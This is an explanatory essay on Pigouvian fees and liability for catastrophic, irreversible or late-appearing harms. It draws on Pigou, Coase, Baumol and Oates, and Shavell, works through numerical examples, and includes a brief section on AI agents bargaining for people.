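# Pigouvian fees for rare, irreversible and hard-to-measure harms

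## Externalities and the fee that corrects them

A Pigouvian fee, also called a Pigouvian tax, is a charge on each unit of an activity, equal to the harm that one more unit does to people other than the buyer and seller. It is named after Arthur Cecil Pigou (1877–1959), a Cambridge economist who worked out why a market can produce too much of something even when every buyer and seller behaves sensibly. Taxes on carbon and alcohol are familiar attempts at such a fee.

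An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and is not included in its price. For example, a laundry downwind of a foundry has to wash its sheets twice, and neither the foundry nor its customers pay for the second wash. The marginal external cost is the harm to others from one more unit of the activity, which in this case is one more ton of iron. A Pigouvian fee adds that cost to the price.

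### Pigou's argument

Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), compared two returns on the same investment. The private net product (he called it the "trade" net product in the first edition) is what one more unit of resources yields to the person who invests it. The social net product is what it yields to everybody, after subtracting any harm to others. Investors move their money until private returns are equal across industries. This also gives the country the largest income its resources can produce if private and social returns coincide, but when they diverge because an industry harms other people, too much money goes into that industry.

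In the fourth edition (1932) Pigou gave a long list of such "incidental uncharged disservices". A landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the neighbour's fields. A factory built in a residential area spoils the sites around it. Cars wear out the roads, and the alcohol trade increases spending on police and prisons. Factory smoke damages buildings and vegetables, and makes households pay more for laundry, cleaning and artificial light.

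Pigou also included war among these harms. If a foreign investment, or the diplomacy that secured it, leads to a war or to preparations against one, he wanted that cost subtracted from the investment's return to find the country's net return, which he thought might easily be negative. He thus treated a rare and enormous harm just as he treated smoke, and in that chapter he gave no method for estimating the cost in advance. He rejected a special tax on all income from foreign investment because only some of those investments carry the danger. He also noticed that some harms are easier to convert into money than others, but deliberately ignored the difference. This matters little in an argument about laundry bills, but it leaves out most of the difficulty of valuing a harm that has no market price.

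These harms fall outside ordinary business dealings because the people who suffer them have no contract with the people who cause them. A town blackened by a factory, for example, has no contract with the factory's owner. Pigou contrasted such harms with the damage done by a tenant farmer who, near the end of a lease, takes so much out of the land that yields stay low for years. The landlord loses, but the two can write a penalty for that damage into the lease.

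Not every loss to an outsider is an external cost. When electric light arrives, the old gasworks loses money, but its customers gain what it loses through lower prices, so there is no net loss for a fee to correct. Charging the newcomer would only protect the gasworks. Pigou called it a fallacy to count such losses against the value of a new invention, as some writers wanted to do.

When a contract cannot cover the harm, the state can change the price. The first edition already recommended "a judicious employment of taxes and bounties" (a bounty is a subsidy), and sometimes direct coercion. As Coase (1960) describes it in *The Problem of Social Cost*, most economists concluded from this that the state should make the factory owner liable for the damage, or charge a tax that varies with the smoke and equals the damage in money. Coase disputed this rule because he thought the parties could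 sometimes bargain their way to a solution.

Historians disagree about how far the rule is Pigou's own. Taxes and bounties are the first remedies he named for uncharged harms, and he wrote that the principle behind them was "susceptible of general application". Aslanbeigui and Oakes, in *On Pigou's Theory of Economic Policy Analysis*, nonetheless call it a mistake to suppose that he advocated taxes on externalities. They read him as analysing policies case by case and hedging each verdict with conditions about the data, the officials and the side effects. Their claim goes a little too far, but Pigou did hedge. In a later chapter he allowed only a prima facie case for intervention wherever self-interest misdirects resources, and warned that public authorities are liable to sectional pressure, corruption and ignorance, the last of which matters most when the harm has never happened.

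### A worked example

In this illustrative example, the q-th unit of a factory's output brings the factory and its customers a combined benefit of 100 − q dollars, so the early units are worth nearly 100 dollars each and the hundredth is worth nothing. Each unit costs 20 dollars to make and puts out smoke that does 30 dollars of damage to the neighbours.

The factory and its customers ignore the smoke. They carry on until the benefit of the last unit has fallen to the cost of making it:

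100 − q = 20, so q = 80.

Once the neighbours count, a unit costs 20 + 30 = 50 dollars, and the best output is lower:

100 − q = 50, so q = 50.

Every unit beyond the 50th costs more than it is worth. The 80th brings 20 dollars of benefit and costs 50, a waste of 30. The waste per unit rises steadily from zero at the 50th unit to 30 dollars at the 80th, so the total waste, which economists call a deadweight loss, is the area of a triangle, ½ × 30 × 30 = 450 dollars.

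A fee of 30 dollars a unit raises the factory's own cost from 20 to 50 dollars a unit, so it stops at 50 units because the next one would lose money. This eliminates the 450 dollars of waste. The official who sets the fee needs to know only that the damage is 30 dollars a unit, not what the output is worth to anybody. Smoke from the remaining 50 units still does 1,500 dollars of damage, but those units are worth producing because each brings at least as much as it costs, including the damage to neighbours.

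In this example every unit does equal damage. Suppose instead that damage builds up, so that the q-th unit does 0.6q dollars' worth. The best output is still 50 (100 − q = 20 + 0.6q), and the right fee is still 30 dollars, the damage from the 50th unit. A fee equal to the average damage at that output, 15 dollars a unit, would be too low and would leave the factory making 65. A fee of 48 dollars, the damage from the 80th and last unit that an uncharged factory makes, would be too high and would cut output to 32. The fee has to equal the marginal external cost at the level of activity that society wants to reach, so when damage rises with output, the official also needs to know something about the benefits.

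### The price at the margin and the money it raises

A fee of 30 dollars on 50 units raises 1,500 dollars. The government can give the money to the neighbours, cut another tax, or mend the roads, as Britain did with the petrol duty and motor-car licence tax that Pigou described. None of these uses changes how much the factory produces, because the next unit still costs it 50 dollars and brings in less. But if the government refunds the factory 30 dollars per unit produced, it cancels the fee. If it spends the 1,500 dollars on something worthless, it loses more than the 450 dollars the fee saved, but output stays at 50 units.

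A flat licence of 1,500 dollars, owed however much the factory makes, would raise as much as the fee but would not correct the externality, because it leaves the cost of producing one more unit at 20 dollars. The factory and its customers gain 3,200 dollars over the cost of production at 80 units and 2,750 dollars at 50 units. Subtracting the licence from both figures leaves 1,700 and 1,250 dollars, so they still do better at 80 units.

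The fee is also not set to match the compensation owed for the damage. In the version where damage builds up, it again raises 1,500 dollars, although total damage at 50 units is 750 dollars.

Taxes meant to raise money work on a different principle. Pigou asked Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge mathematician, how a government could raise a given sum from taxes on goods while doing the least harm to welfare. Stiglitz (2015), in *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation*, explains the answer Ramsey published in 1927. In the simplest case, the tax on a good should be higher the less its buyers and sellers respond to price. Such a tax does less harm because it changes behaviour very little. But Stiglitz points out that the heaviest taxes then fall on necessities, which poor people in particular keep buying at almost any price.

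A corrective fee is meant to change behaviour. The harm determines its rate, and the response of buyers and sellers determines how far the activity then falls. Even in the factory example, the corrective rate differs from the rate that raises the most money. Revenue is highest at a fee of 40 dollars, which brings in 1,600 dollars on an output of 40 units. That is 100 dollars more than the corrective fee raises, but the public loses ten units that were worth making. A corrective fee can also succeed while raising nothing. If the factory could stop its smoke with a filter at 5 dollars a unit, a fee charged on the smoke itself would lead it to fit the filter and pay no fee.

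### From certain damage to risk

Factory smoke does its damage every day. A chemical depot does none in almost every year and then, perhaps once, a great deal. The same fee can cover it if expected harm takes the place of certain harm. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and the fee equals what one more unit adds to it:

fee per unit = increase in probability from one more unit × loss if the harm occurs.

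Suppose, again for illustration, that each extra tank at the depot raises the yearly chance of an explosion by 1 in 100,000, and that an explosion would do 200 million dollars of damage to the town. The fee is then 2,000 dollars per tank per year. The owner pays it in all the years when nothing explodes, and keeps a tank only if the tank earns more than that. To the owner this may look like a charge for nothing. But the town bore the risk in each of those years, and the fee is the price of the risk. (If an extra tank would also make the explosion bigger, the fee needs a second term, the existing probability multiplied by the increase in the loss.)

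The formula treats a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 200 million dollars as equal to a certain loss of 2,000 dollars. Most people give large losses more weight than that, which is why they buy insurance for more than its expected payout. For a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure, the fee should probably be at least the expected harm.

For road accidents, the inputs to the formula come from records of millions of journeys, thousands of crashes, and the resulting repair and hospital bills. Other harms lack such records. A rare harm has no run of past cases from which to estimate its probability. An irreversible harm has no repair bill from which to estimate the size of the loss. When a harm is late to appear, the link between a unit and the harm it does becomes clear only after it is too late to charge for that unit, and perhaps after the firm has closed. If a harm is hard to measure,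 there may be no "one more unit" to count, which tempts governments to charge for something they can count, such as fuel or computing power.

A harm can have one of these features without the others. Asbestos disease takes decades to appear, but doctors have recorded many cases. Extinction is irreversible, but biologists can sometimes date it to within a few years. The fee is hardest to set when a harm has all four features.

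Even with every input known, the size of a harm can cause trouble of its own. Imagine a firm with assets of 50 billion dollars, whose activity carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a loss of 1 trillion dollars to other people. These figures too are illustrative. The expected harm is

1/1,000 × 1 trillion dollars = 1 billion dollars a year.

That 1 billion dollars is the total for the whole firm. Turning it into a fee per unit requires knowing how much each unit adds to the danger. If the firm runs 1,000 units of the activity and all of them add equally, each raises the probability by one in a million, and the fee is 1 million dollars per unit. If all the danger comes from 100 of them, the fee should be 10 million dollars on each of those and nothing on the other 900. Both schedules collect 1 billion dollars, but only the one that matches the true source of the danger gives the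 firm a reason to cut back in the right place.

The firm can afford 1 billion dollars a year, which is 2 per cent of its assets. But if the disaster happened and a court held the firm liable for all the harm, its assets would cover only 5 per cent of the damages, and the victims would bear the remaining 950 billion dollars.

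## Why governments charge fees where property rights cannot reach

The people who stand to lose those 950 billion dollars have a reason to bargain with the firm before anything goes wrong. They could pay it to be more careful or, if the law let them forbid the activity, sell it their permission. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that such bargains can make a Pigouvian fee unnecessary. His argument works well when a few neighbours face an obvious nuisance, but it fails for a catastrophic risk.

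### Bargaining over cattle

Coase began by arguing that both parties contribute to the harm. When cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy crops, the damage depends on the presence of both the cattle and the crops. Protecting the farmer hurts the rancher, so the question is which loss is larger.

In his example, crops sell for $1 a ton. The first steer destroys one ton a year, the second destroys two more, the third another three and the fourth another four. Suppose also that each steer earns the rancher $2.50 a year after the cost of keeping it, a figure added here for illustration. The best herd size is then two steers, because a third would earn $2.50 but destroy $3 worth of crops.

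If the law makes the rancher pay for the crops, he stops at two steers. If the law lets his cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to 3 dollars a year to be rid of the third steer, and the rancher will accept anything above 2.50, so he again keeps two. Keeping the third costs him 3 dollars a year under either law, as damages he owes or as a payment he turns down, so the law determines who pays but not how many steers he keeps.

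The parties can also reduce the harm by changing what the victim does. Coase imagined a field whose crop sells for 12 dollars and costs 10 to grow, leaving the farmer a profit of 2 dollars. If the rancher owes 3 dollars a year for damage there, both gain when the rancher pays the farmer between 2 and 3 dollars to leave the field unplanted.

Economists call the general result the Coase theorem. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights. The further claim that the outcome is the same either way holds only when the stakes are small compared with the parties' wealth. When the risk is deadly, the outcome can depend on who holds the rights, because a person can pay no more than everything he owns to escape the risk but may refuse any sum to accept it.

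Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it, and the cost of doing all this can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides.

### Why the bargain fails for a catastrophe

People can only bargain over a right that one of them holds and can sell. In an English case of 1890 that Coase discusses, a pub called the Jolly Anglers ventilated its cellar through an old well in a neighbour's yard, until the neighbour blocked the well. The judge made him unblock it because the air moved through "a strictly defined channel". An earlier court had refused to help a householder whose chimneys smoked after the people next door raised their wall, because he was claiming a share of the general current of air. Courts find it easier to assign rights to things with clear boundaries,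 and freedom from a pandemic is more like the general current of air than the air in a channel.

Bargaining also requires that the people at risk be few. Oates and Baumol (1975), in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, point out that it needs small numbers on both sides, because even a lone polluter cannot easily strike a deal with a large and varied public. The firm with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a trillion-dollar loss imposes an expected harm of 1 billion dollars a year, or 12.5 cents per person if the loss would fall equally on 8 billion people. If finding and consulting each person costs a dollar, a single round of talks costs 8 billion dollars, eight times the expected yearly harm.

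Some of the people who would be harmed do not exist yet, so they cannot bargain with the firm. They cannot name a price for a habitable world if the law gives them a right to one, or pay the firm to stop if the law gives it a right to take the risk. A trustee could bargain for them, but would have to guess their price, much as an official has to guess a fee.

If the firm instead has the right to go ahead, the public must pay it to reduce the danger. Nobody can sell this safety to one person and withhold it from another, just as a dam protects every household in a valley, including those that didn't help pay for it. Economists call such protection a public good, and the danger a public bad. Someone who spends a dollar on reducing a risk to 8 billion people gets one eight-billionth of the benefit, so nearly everyone waits for somebody else to pay.

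Giving the right to the victims instead creates a holdout problem. Suppose a laboratory worth 1 million dollars to its owner needs the consent of 100 neighbours, each of whom would accept the risk for 5,000 dollars. A deal would leave the owner and neighbours 500,000 dollars in gains to share. But every neighbour has a veto, and if each asks for slightly more than 10,000 dollars, the total exceeds the laboratory's value and the owner gives up.

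Anyone able to cause the disaster has a kind of veto too. Oates and Baumol mention a wartime blackout, in which a single unshielded light can endanger everyone. If ten laboratories could each start an epidemic, paying nine of them to stop still leaves the public exposed to the tenth, which can name its price. The payments would also encourage new laboratories to open. Coase noticed that a rancher might enlarge his herd just to extract more money from the farmer, but he treated this as a manoeuvre before the parties settle, and no settlement is final if new laboratories can keep opening.

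Even parties willing to make a deal have to check that the other side keeps its word. A farmer can check a neighbor's promise to keep fewer steers by counting them. But if a firm promises to cut a yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, its customers will probably see no disaster in their lifetimes whether it keeps the promise or breaks it. And if a new disease does appear, it may be impossible to tell whether it came from a laboratory, or which one.

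### The case for a fee, and the objections

A fee avoids several of these obstacles because it does not require the consent of everyone affected. A government can charge the firm on behalf of the whole public, so no victim can hold out for a better price, and it can count harm to people who are not yet born. Coase partly agreed. He thought government regulation was particularly likely to improve matters when a harm affects many people, as smoke normally does, and bargaining is therefore expensive. But the government still needs to know which activity adds to the danger, and by how much. The fee also applies only within its borders, so a laboratory abroad can still hold out.

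Coase complained that economists compared an unregulated market with an ideal world and recommended whatever seemed to close the gap, without asking what else a real tax would change. In his example, a factory's smoke does 100 dollars of damage a year. A tax of 100 dollars a year leads the owner to install a device that prevents the smoke and costs 90 dollars a year to run. If the residents could have moved away or protected themselves for 40 dollars a year, the device wastes 50 dollars a year.

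A fee of 40 dollars, the cost that remains if the residents take the cheaper course and move, would avoid this waste. The factory would pay the fee and keep emitting smoke, and the residents would move because they receive none of the money. Coase recognized this solution but could not imagine how anyone would collect the necessary data. His objection is a good one for a chemical depot beside a town, because a fee on the depot does not discourage more people from settling next to it. The objection is much weaker for a danger to the whole world, because nobody can avoid that danger by moving.

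Coase aimed his complaint about ideal worlds at the "usual treatment" of the subject rather than at Pigou by name. Medema (2020) traces the first reference to a "Pigovian tradition" in externality theory to Coase's article, and Pigou had warned about ignorant and corruptible officials. Still, Coase was right to ask for a comparison between real alternatives, and an imperfect fee can do well in such a comparison. In the earlier factory example, the correct fee is 30 dollars. Charging nothing wastes 450 dollars, while a fee of 15 or 45 dollars wastes only 112.50. Any fee between zero and 60 dollars is better than none, before counting the cost of collection. But a fee of 80 dollars or more shuts the factory and wastes 1,250 dollars.

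James Buchanan, an American economist, raised a different problem in 1969. A monopolist already produces too little, because it restricts output to keep its price high, and a fee makes it produce even less. Suppose the same factory is the only seller. To sell another unit it has to lower the price of all the others, so its extra revenue from the q-th unit is 100 − 2q dollars rather than 100 − q. Without a fee it stops where

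100 − 2q = 20, so q = 40.

An output of 40 units is 10 short of the best output, which is 50 even after counting the harm from the smoke. This shortfall wastes ½ × 10 × 10 = 50 dollars. A fee of 30 dollars cuts output to 25 and increases the waste to ½ × 25 × 25 = 312.50 dollars.

The result holds only if the damage is modest. If each unit did 70 dollars of damage, the best output would be 10 and the monopolist would still make 40, wasting 450 dollars. A fee of 70 dollars would cut output to 5 and the waste to 12.50 dollars. Buchanan's objection is therefore weakest where the expected harm per unit is large. Oates and Baumol also worried that big firms with market power, such as carmakers, might pass the fee on to customers without making a cleaner product. A monopolist that minimises its costs would not do this, but they were not sure that all monopolists minimise their costs.

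Politics is a more serious difficulty. The Tax Foundation's *Earth Day Blog Post* observes that the case for the tax assumes a benevolent government that special interests do not influence. Public choice economists, who treat politicians and officials as self-interested, questioned that assumption. It looks especially doubtful for a fee on catastrophic risk. A handful of firms would notice the bill every year, while each person it protects would gain a few cents, and the unborn have no vote. A fee that is too low also causes no visible damage until the disaster. Defenders of fees can reply that special interests also lobby the legislatures that write property law. According to Oates and Baumol, fees do have one practical advantage over bans, because tax offices send out bills routinely, while a ban depends on somebody detecting a violation and deciding to prosecute.

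Free-market environmentalists would rather strengthen victims' rights than trust officials. They regard pollution as a trespass on a person's body or property, and want courts to let the victim stop it or collect damages under tort law (the law of civil wrongs). Polluters would then have to buy permission, and no official would have to estimate the harm. This works best when the victim can identify the polluter. For example, in an 1879 case a London doctor won an injunction against a confectioner whose machinery disturbed his consulting room, and the two men could still bargain over it.

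In another of Coase's cases, fumes from a chemical works had darkened a neighbour's coconut matting. The judge said the neighbour could ask for relief if he could trace the damage to the works. But the damage was accidental and occasional and the manufacturer took careful precautions, so the judge refused to stop the works and left the neighbour to sue for damages. Leaving the victim to sue may be reasonable for matting, but after a catastrophe there may be nobody alive to sue and no defendant able to pay. A stricter rule that let anyone block any risk in advance would give 8 billion people a veto and stop even ordinary driving.

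### Choosing a target and adjusting the fee

None of these replies shows how much an official should charge. *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (Baumol and Oates, 1971) treats this as the main problem with Pigou's remedy. Damage to health or scenery is hard to price, and the correct fee depends on the damage at the best level of activity, which nobody has yet observed. An official could base the fee on today's damage and revise it as the damage fell, but Baumol and Oates doubted that these revisions would always lead to the correct fee.

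A more modest aim is to meet a standard the government picks, such as a minimum level of oxygen in a river. The government charges all polluters the same fee per unit of waste and raises the fee if the river falls short. Setting the fee this way requires information about the cost of reducing pollution but not about the value of the damage. A. H. Barnett lists Baumol's 1972 article among the works that recommended this approach.

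The method meets the standard at the lowest total cost. A firm will reduce its waste as long as removing another unit costs less than the fee. Since every firm faces the same fee, they all stop at the same marginal cost, and shifting reductions from one firm to another could not save money. Suppose two factories each emit 100 tons and the government wants to halve the total. One can remove a ton for 1 dollar and the other for 10 dollars. Ordering each to remove 50 tons costs 50 + 500 = 550 dollars. A fee of 2 dollars a ton leads the first factory to remove all 100 tons for 100 dollars, while the second keeps emitting and pays the fee. The government does not need to know either factory's costs, because it can start with a low fee and raise it until the total has halved.

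Baumol and Oates cite an estimate by Kneese and Bower that uniform charges would reach a given level of water quality for about half the cost of direct controls. Their proof also covers monopolists that minimise costs and cannot influence the prices of what they buy. Baumol and Oates admit that the standards are somewhat arbitrary, and would use the method only where there is good evidence that the damage is large and that reducing it is fairly cheap.

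Setting a fee by trial and error also requires a measurement that responds to the fee before serious harm occurs. If the first fee on river pollution is too low, some fish die and the official raises it. For a rare catastrophe, the only direct measurement is whether it has happened. If an official wants to keep the risk at 1 in 1,000 a year but sets the fee too low, the true risk might be 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99 per cent at the lower risk and still 90 per cent at the higher one, so the official would learn almost nothing from such a decade, though firms would probably cite it as a reason to cut the fee.

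It would take about 330 years without a disaster for the evidence to favour the lower risk by 20 to 1. If the true risk were 1 in 100, the chance of at least one disaster in that time would be 96 per cent. The government can raise the fee on other depots after one explodes, but nobody would be left to correct the fee after a disaster that destroyed the society it was meant to protect.

Officials could adjust the fee to meet a target for something they can observe, such as the number of tanks at a depot or the number of safety breaches, but to choose that target they would need to estimate how tanks or breaches affect the danger, which is the information they lack. They also cannot be sure that firms will respond to a new fee quickly enough. For this reason, Oates and Baumol wanted ceilings on pollution as well as fees wherever there is a known danger point.

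Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, agree that fees and bargaining work poorly under uncertainty and disagreement. They propose payments that depend partly on publicly observable outcomes, so that nobody has to disclose private information. This could help with harms that appear regularly, but when the outcome is a catastrophe, the payment again comes too late.

### Bargaining by AI agents

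If governments charge fees because bargaining is expensive, cheaper bargaining should reduce the need for fees. In his 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could make many such fees and rules unnecessary. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, an AI company, but wrote in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having a software agent that negotiates for them based on their preferences. The agent of a family with an asthmatic child would charge a diesel truck a high price to enter their street, and the truck's agent would pay or choose another route. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and quote a factory one price for extra pollution. A negotiation that costs 10,000 dollars in legal fees today might cost pennies.

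Krier's answer to holdouts is a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the least she would accept, software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price if the deal goes through. Krier argues that exaggerating would risk the deal without increasing the payment, but this is true only if the price does not depend on the figures. If the club sets the price at the highest minimum, the homeowner with that minimum can raise everyone's payment by exaggerating. If the developer fixes it in advance, one honest refusal can block a project worth building. Krier also suggests taxing people on the value they claim, which would make exaggeration expensive. This may work for houses, but it is hard to see how it would work for a person's life.

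Agents like these could make it much easier to bargain with very large numbers of people. At a tenth of a cent each, consulting 8 billion people would cost 8 million dollars, far less than an expected harm of 1 billion dollars a year. But the agents would not supply the missing knowledge about the risk. The truck's agent can negotiate because both sides know a truck is coming and roughly what its fumes do. Agents also cannot learn the preferences of people who have not been born.

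Krier concedes that bargaining cannot handle catastrophic risk. Somebody who wants to release a pathogen will not take part in a market, and a discovery that let one person threaten civilisation would be "not an externality to be bargained over". He wants the state to prohibit such dangers. His examples mostly involve malice or technologies that nobody should have, so they do not settle what to do about a lawful laboratory that develops useful medicines but has a small chance of a terrible accident. The public cannot bargain with the laboratory effectively, and a ban would sacrifice the medicines. A fee could make the laboratory pay for the risk, if somebody can estimate the expected harm.

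## Charging before the harm or after it

Under ex post liability, a court measures the damage after a laboratory accident and orders the owner to pay that amount, so it doesn't need to estimate beforehand how likely the accident was. A Pigouvian fee on risk is an ex ante fee, which the firm pays before any harm occurs, based on the expected harm.

In simple cases, a fee charged before the harm and liability imposed after it have the same effect. At the chemical depot described earlier, the fee is 2,000 dollars a year for each extra tank. Under liability, the owner pays nothing in most years, but each extra tank adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a 200-million-dollar bill, which also costs 2,000 dollars a year on average. A risk-neutral owner, who cares only about average costs, will keep the same number of tanks either way. The effects differ when the owner misjudges the risk, avoids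 being sued or cannot pay.

### Who needs to know what, and when

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors that decide whether liability or a safety rule works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The same factors matter for an ex ante fee because, like a safety rule, officials have to set it in advance.

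Under strict liability, where a firm pays whenever it causes harm, the court needs to know who caused the accident and how much damage it did, but not how probable it was. The firm has to estimate that probability beforehand, when deciding how many tanks to keep and what to spend on safety. This usually makes sense because the firm knows how old the valves are and whether the night shift follows the rules. But a firm that underestimates the danger will also underestimate what it is likely to pay. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that liability for the harm done fails for this reason when developers are more optimistic than society.

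Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The court has to decide which precautions were worth their cost, so it needs some of the same information about risk as an official who sets a fee. But the court has the advantage of judging one accident that has already happened, while the official has to assess every depot in advance and revise the assessment whenever a depot changes.

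Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, assumes that officials cannot collect all this information. The danger from an oil tanker depends on the strength of its hull and on the fisheries and beaches near its route, but the tax in his model depends only on how much oil the firm ships. The best tax of this kind equals the average expected harm per unit across all firms, so it is too high for safer firms and too low for more dangerous ones.

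Suppose two shipping firms each gain 100 − q thousand dollars from their q-th voyage. Each voyage does 10 thousand dollars of expected harm if the careful firm makes it and 50 thousand if the careless firm does. The careful firm should make 90 voyages and the careless one 50. A uniform fee of 30 thousand dollars per voyage leads both to make 70, which wastes ½ × 20 × 20 = 200 thousand dollars at each firm, or 400 thousand in total. Strict liability leads each firm to make the right number, as long as victims always sue.

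If the victims sue only half the time, the firms expect to pay 5 and 25 thousand dollars a voyage. They make 95 and 75 voyages, and the total waste is 325 thousand dollars, still less than under the fee. If victims sue one time in ten, the waste rises to 1,053 thousand dollars. The uniform fee does better once the chance of a lawsuit falls below about 45 per cent. Shavell proves that there is always such a threshold, though its level depends on how much the firms differ. If all firms were equally dangerous, the fee would be right for all of them.

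The two charges work better together. Suppose victims sue half the time and the government adds a fee of 15 thousand dollars, half the average expected harm. The careful firm then expects to pay 20 thousand dollars a voyage and makes 80 voyages, while the careless one expects to pay 40 thousand and makes 60. Total waste falls to 100 thousand dollars. Shavell's general result is that firms should be fully liable for the harm they do, and that a tax should only "take up the slack" from lawsuits that nobody brings.

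He also considers precautions, such as training the crew, hiring a pilot boat to guide the tanker into port or fitting sonar. Officials may find these expensive to verify, or the firm may choose them after officials have set the tax. A tax on oil shipped gives the firm no reason to take these precautions, because they don't lower its tax bill. The firm will ship the right amount of oil given how dangerous its tankers are, but the tankers will be more dangerous than they should be.

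Shavell conjectures that taxes suit pollution of the air and of large bodies of water, where a ton does about the same harm whichever firm emits it and victims struggle to prove which firm did. He thinks liability suits most accidents, because firms differ a great deal and can take many precautions. His longer article, *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution to the Problem* (2011), adds that liability is cheaper to run because courts act only when harm occurs. Catastrophic risks are awkward because precautions matter a great deal, as with oil spills, which favours liability, but the firm may be able to pay for only a small part of the harm.

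### When the damages exceed the firm's assets

A judgment-proof firm has assets smaller than the harm it could cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with 30,000 dollars who could cause an accident costing 100,000. He can lose only 30,000 dollars, so he treats the accident as if it cost that much. Shavell points out that, for the same reason, an electric utility with assets of 100 million dollars may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage when it should have built something else, and may then spend too little on making the plant safe.

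The second mistake can be written as a formula, which Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, uses to combine limited assets with missed lawsuits. Let x be what the firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, h the harm, y the firm's assets and q the chance that victims sue successfully. Society wants the firm to choose the x that minimises

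x + p(x) × h,

but the firm minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is whichever of the harm and the assets is smaller. Society would like the firm to keep spending until the last dollar reduces expected harm by one dollar. The firm stops when the last dollar reduces its own expected payment by one dollar.

The example firm from earlier has assets of 50 billion dollars and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a loss of 1 trillion. If victims are certain to sue, the firm expects to pay 50 million dollars a year (1/1,000 × 50 billion), which is 5 per cent of the expected harm of 1 billion. The firm will therefore stop increasing its safety spending at a point where one more dollar would still prevent 20 dollars of expected harm.

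Suppose a precaution costing 200 million dollars a year would halve the risk to 1 in 2,000. It would reduce expected harm by 500 million dollars a year, so it is worth taking. But the firm's expected payment would fall by only 25 million dollars, from 50 million to 25 million, so the firm would not take the precaution.

Whether a fee corrects this depends on how officials calculate it. If they charge a flat 1 billion dollars a year whatever precautions the firm takes, the firm still has no reason to take this one. If the fee falls to 500 million dollars when the risk halves, the firm saves 500 million in fees by spending 200 million on the precaution. The table gives the firm's expected payments under several arrangements, in millions of dollars a year.

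| Arrangement | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving | Worth 200 million to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, if the firm could pay in full | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | Yes |
| Liability up to the firm's assets | 50 | 25 | 25 | No |
| Flat fee | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | No |
| Flat fee of 950 plus liability | 1,000 | 975 | 25 | No |
| Fee that falls with the risk | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | Yes |
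| Fee that falls with the risk, from 950 to 475, plus liability | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | Yes |

If liability stays in force, the fee should cover only the expected harm that liability leaves out, which is 950 million dollars a year without the precaution. A full fee of 1 billion on top of liability would charge the firm 1.05 billion for 1 billion of expected harm. Shavell's formal result that a fee should make up for liability's shortfall concerns harm that does not lead to a lawsuit, and he leaves limited assets out of that model for simplicity. But he notes that a firm can often pay a tax on expected harm in full even when it could not pay for the harm itself.

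Liability is worth keeping even though it covers so little. Suppose another precaution also halves the risk but costs only 10 million dollars a year. If the officials don't know about it, the fee doesn't reward the firm for taking it. Liability still gives the firm a reason to take it, since spending 10 million dollars saves the firm 25 million.

A flat fee can also stop an activity that ought to go ahead. Suppose the firm's work is worth 800 million dollars a year before any payments for risk. With the expensive precaution, the expected harm would be 500 million and the precaution would cost 200 million, leaving society a gain of 100 million. A flat fee of 1 billion dollars would lead the firm to close, whereas a fee that falls with the risk would keep it open and make it safer. Under liability alone, the firm would carry on even if its work were worth only 60 million dollars a year, because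 it expects to pay 50 million. Society would then lose 940 million a year on average.

Switching from strict liability to negligence helps a little. Shavell shows that a negligence rule gives a firm with limited assets a stronger reason to take care, because a firm that takes enough care isn't liable at all. In this example, the firm would avoid an expected payment of 50 million dollars rather than just halving it. It would therefore spend up to 50 million on the precaution, compared with 25 million under strict liability, but the precaution is worth up to 500 million. Negligence also worsens the first mistake Shavell describes, because a firm that takes enough care pays nothing for the danger that remains, so it has no reason to do less of a dangerous activity.

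None of these charges would fully compensate the victims. Even if the government saved all the revenue, a fund collecting $1 billion a year would take 1,000 years to reach $1 trillion, ignoring interest. The case for the fee is that it makes the disaster less likely.

### Late harms, missing proof and missing firms

Delay, like limited assets, can lead a firm to pay less than the harm it causes. Lawyers speak of long-tail claims when an injury appears many years after the conduct that caused it. *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution* gives asbestos, and hazardous waste that slowly leaks into groundwater, as typical examples. Asbestos-related illness appears at least 20 years, and often 30 or 40, after a person breathes in the fibres, according to a Cato Institute article on the bankruptcy of the asbestos company Manville.

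Many firms will have closed by then. If, for illustration, 3 per cent of firms close each year, only about 40 per cent are left after 30 years. Each firm can therefore expect to pay for at most about 40 per cent of the harm it does today, even if it has ample assets and the victims can prove everything. Some legal time limits have also run from the date of the exposure or injury, so a claim could expire before the victim knew of the injury. A growing number of places now start the clock when the victim discovers the injury.

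A fee charged at the time of exposure would be collected even if the firm later failed. But officials would have to know about the harm already, and an official who did not know that asbestos caused disease would have charged nothing for it. A court can make the surviving firms pay once doctors have found the connection. For harms that nobody foresees, late liability is therefore better than a fee of zero, although it can influence a firm's decisions only if the firm suspects that a harm might be discovered later.

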